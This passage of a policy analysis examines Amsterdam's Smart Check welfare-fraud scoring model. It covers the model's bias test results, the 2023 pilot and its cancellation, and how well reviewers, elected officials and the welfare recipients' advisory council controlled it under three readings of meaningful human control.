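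The first sign is the hardest to avoid with a fast-moving technology. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of its part in the forum on agents, acknowledges that decisions "are de facto being made" while people debate them. A late process can still be useful if it has the power to withdraw a system or change its rules. If it can only recommend improvements to a system already in use everywhere, the people affected can no longer choose whether to delegate.

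The example in the last row comes from Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy*, which examines how European bodies write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. If a company follows these standards, its high-risk systems are legally presumed to comply with the Act, including its rules on human oversight. Industry and technical experts dominate the committees, while civil society groups and affected communities have a limited role that often depends on what they can afford. A lender could hold a well-run assembly on postcodes, but a committee that few applicants have heard of would still decide what the lender's credit officer must be able to see and do.

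## A worked case from Amsterdam's welfare office

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would score each welfare application and flag the ones worth investigating. City staff reviewed the flags, an elected council oversaw the executive, and an advisory council represented welfare recipients, so the case tests all three readings of human control.

The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The accuracy of the figures therefore depends partly on the city's honesty, though Lighthouse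 Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* mentions no sign of tampering.

### The model and its purpose

Ordinarily, a caseworker reviews each application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants under investigation may also have to wait longer for money. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants, and investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of those cases.

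The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. People who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

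Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

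The training data had two weaknesses. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. Also, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged 7% of people, so the model was likely to flag too many.

### Bias tests and the pilot

To test for bias, the city had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model show why this was difficult.

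| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants in every row except the third, where it looks unfair to Dutch ones. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

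Meeting that standard would still have left a gap between the two groups in the last row. Each figure in that row is the figure in the second row divided by the share of the group's applications that did not deserve investigation. The table implies that this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. Officials chose between these measures, and in doing so decided whose burden mattered most.

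By the city's standard, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also biased against men. When the city examined its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and did the reverse among the other applications. This removed most of the gap by nationality. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still treat smaller groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports later found that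 reweighting had made things worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

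Staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 he had decided to stop. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, despite the bias it had found in their decisions.

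### Purpose and affected people

To judge Smart Check, we first need to ask what human control was for. The city mainly wanted accuracy, equal treatment and fewer debts, and careful reviewers can serve those purposes without involving applicants. The Participation Council, the advisory body for welfare recipients, also questioned whether the city should experiment on recipients at all. That is a question of consent and democratic engagement, and the reviewers could not answer it on the recipients' behalf.

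The second step is to list those people. The pilot most directly affected the applicants, along with partners and children who depended on the same income. Future applicants also had an interest, because the city hoped to make the system permanent. So did the caseworkers whose screening it would replace, and taxpayers, though most individual taxpayers had little at stake.

Applicants had a high stake in the system and could not avoid it, since there was no rival welfare office to apply to. Under the procedure for sorting affected people, they were owed either a choice of their own or a share in decisions about delegation and rules. The city recognised applicants as affected and tested several groups separately, but its list did not include parents, and nobody at the city looked for the harm to them.

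### The reviewers' power

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, describes three stages of human review. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a second investigated and gave an opinion, and then an employee of the income department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions on avoiding automation bias and trained reviewers to use the model's output.

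On paper, this meets most of the conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers could reject a flag, and the model's design let them see which data had led to it. The pilot results are some evidence that they did reject flags, because a flag counted as wrong only if staff concluded that the application did not warrant investigation. The timing of that conclusion matters because applicants were spared an investigation if a reviewer dismissed the flag after reading the file, but not if an investigator found nothing after a home visit.

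The reviewers' control was probably real, but it is unproven because the register entry gives no override rates, minutes per case or error rates for them. Accounts of the screening itself also differ. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, an unflagged application got a second look only if someone in the income department happened to notice a problem.

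### The line to elected politicians

The chain of accountability was weak at first but had strengthened by the end of the project. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work and in the same month officials planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Members never learned the project's exact cost.

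Yet an identifiable politician, Groot Wassink, had the power to stop the system and used it. He later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased pilot very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He answered for the decision before anyone forced him to, as accountable politicians should. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, also attributes the pilot's end partly to growing political pressure.

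By then, the city had begun to fix the earlier part of the chain. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the municipal audit office dated 10 October, the executive agreed that high-risk algorithms should need its approval. It also promised to discuss bias with the city council. Neither promise would have given the council a vote on each system.

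Many of the affected people could vote for that council, because Dutch municipal elections are open to EU citizens and to long-term residents of other nationalities. However, the register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, could mislead these voters. It marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate, and it does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

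### What applicants could refuse or contest

Every application for living costs was to go through Smart Check, and the register entry describes no way to opt out. An applicant could refuse the check only by giving up the benefit. The system therefore fails the every-person reading of meaningful human control over the choice to delegate.

Applicants had more power over the final decision. The explanatory notes to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), a later ordinance on advice from welfare recipients, mention complaints, formal objections and appeals as routes for individuals. But suppose an investigator examines a mother's bank records, finds nothing and grants her the benefit. She has nothing to appeal, although the model has caused the harm that the city meant to prevent. The right to contest automated decisions under the GDPR probably would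 not have helped her either, because people made the final decision.

She could object to a flag only if she knew about it. It is unclear whether the city told pilot applicants individually that a model would score them. In its letter of October 2023, the executive treated telling people personally about algorithms as a future improvement, which suggests it was not yet normal practice.

Complaint numbers are a poor measure of how often something went wrong. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from Groot Wassink to the city council in 2024, counts 301 complaints over three years about how welfare staff treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had "discrimination" in their description. Applicants could not see, for instance, that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

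A better appeals process might not have won applicants over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and left their basic rejection unchanged. Some recipients may object to delegating these decisions at all.

### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to the members' criticism, the city reduced the number of variables and excluded some that could introduce bias, such as age.

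In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. It wrote that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It then had no further part in the project. The city went ahead with Smart Check, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved.

The argument from the 3% figure is weaker than it looks, because Smart Check also screened for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. The council had a better argument, the risk of discrimination, which its member Anke van der Vliet gave as one of its reasons. Two months after the letter, the city's own test found bias in the first model.

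Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, because an earlier Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the national government resigned over the affair in 2021. Someone who might face an investigation can also reasonably demand stronger evidence than the official who hopes to make investigations more efficient does.

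The council therefore changed some of the rules but not the decision to delegate. Smart Check ended 20 months after the council's letter, because of the pilot's results and the politics around them. The council's limited influence places the process at level 1 of the Democracy Levels, the advisory level. Its 15 members were much closer to the affected group than a random sample of the city would have been, but it is unclear how much they consulted other recipients, who numbered about 35,000 by the end of 2024.

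Amsterdam's account of the episode is incomplete. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* includes a rule that the city should explain its choices "honestly and clearly". It presents Smart Check as an example of participation and credits the council with "valuable input", but doesn't mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), attributes this to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The executive had proposed the abolition in December, soon after the pilot was cancelled, but the notice does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone does not show a connection. A year later the city created a new Advisory Council. The executive appoints its members and must explicitly consider advice that arrives on time. Former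 members of the old council cannot join, which the city says makes room for other people. The new council can still only advise, so it could not have stopped Smart Check either.

### Verdicts under the three readings

| What there was to choose | At least one human | Each applicant | The applicants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Satisfied: officials started the pilot and an alderman ended it | Failed: every application went through the model | Failed: the city continued after the Participation Council objected |
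| The objective | Satisfied: officials set the aims and the fairness standard | Hard to apply, since everyone shared one system | Failed: the council could comment but not decide |
| The rules | Satisfied: city staff chose the variables and the cut-off | Failed: applicants had no known choice over which data the model used | Partly satisfied: the council's advice removed some variables |
| The single outcome | Probably satisfied: staff reviewed flags and made the decisions, but without published override figures | Partly satisfied: applicants could contest the decision but probably not the flag | Failed, though few people would want fellow applicants to rule on their case |

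Smart Check satisfies the some-human reading but fails the other two, and there is some doubt about the reviewers even on the first. Its failure to perform does not by itself decide between the readings. If the Participation Council had been able to stop the biased pilot, it would have done so, but applicants would then have faced caseworkers who were also biased.

### Redesigning Smart Check for each reading

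To remove the remaining doubt on the some-human reading, the city could have recorded every rejected flag and had a second reviewer blindly check a sample of applications. It would also have needed to investigate some people at random to learn what both the model and the caseworkers missed. Groot Wassink proposed such random checks in a 2024 letter as a way to measure human bias. The checks would take staff time and subject more innocent people to investigation. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would include about 970 people who had not committed fraud.

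To give everyone affected meaningful control, the city could have told applicants about the model and let them choose screening by a caseworker instead, with no delay or added suspicion. Keeping enough trained caseworkers would have reduced the expected savings. Applicants would also have needed the bias figures to choose sensibly, since the first model gave non-Dutch men reason to prefer a caseworker and Dutch women reason to prefer the model. If many people had chosen on that basis, the pilot's results would have been harder to interpret. Letting applicants respond to a flag before an investigation began would also have helped, though it could have delayed payment.

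The collective reading would have required applicants or their representatives to make a binding decision on whether to build Smart Check, and then on its fairness standard. If the Participation Council had held that power, the project would almost certainly have ended in March 2022. The city would have saved some money but given up the chance of a better model. It might never have measured its caseworkers' bias, although it could have done that without building a model.

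A binding vote would also have let 15 unelected people overrule an elected government on how to spend public money. As a compromise, the city could have treated the Participation Council's refusal as final unless the city council overrode it in a public vote and published its reasons. That would be level 2, so it might not fully satisfy the collective reading, and it would have delayed the project by some months. But the city council would have had to debate Smart Check in 2022, a year before its members learned that the pilot was about to begin.
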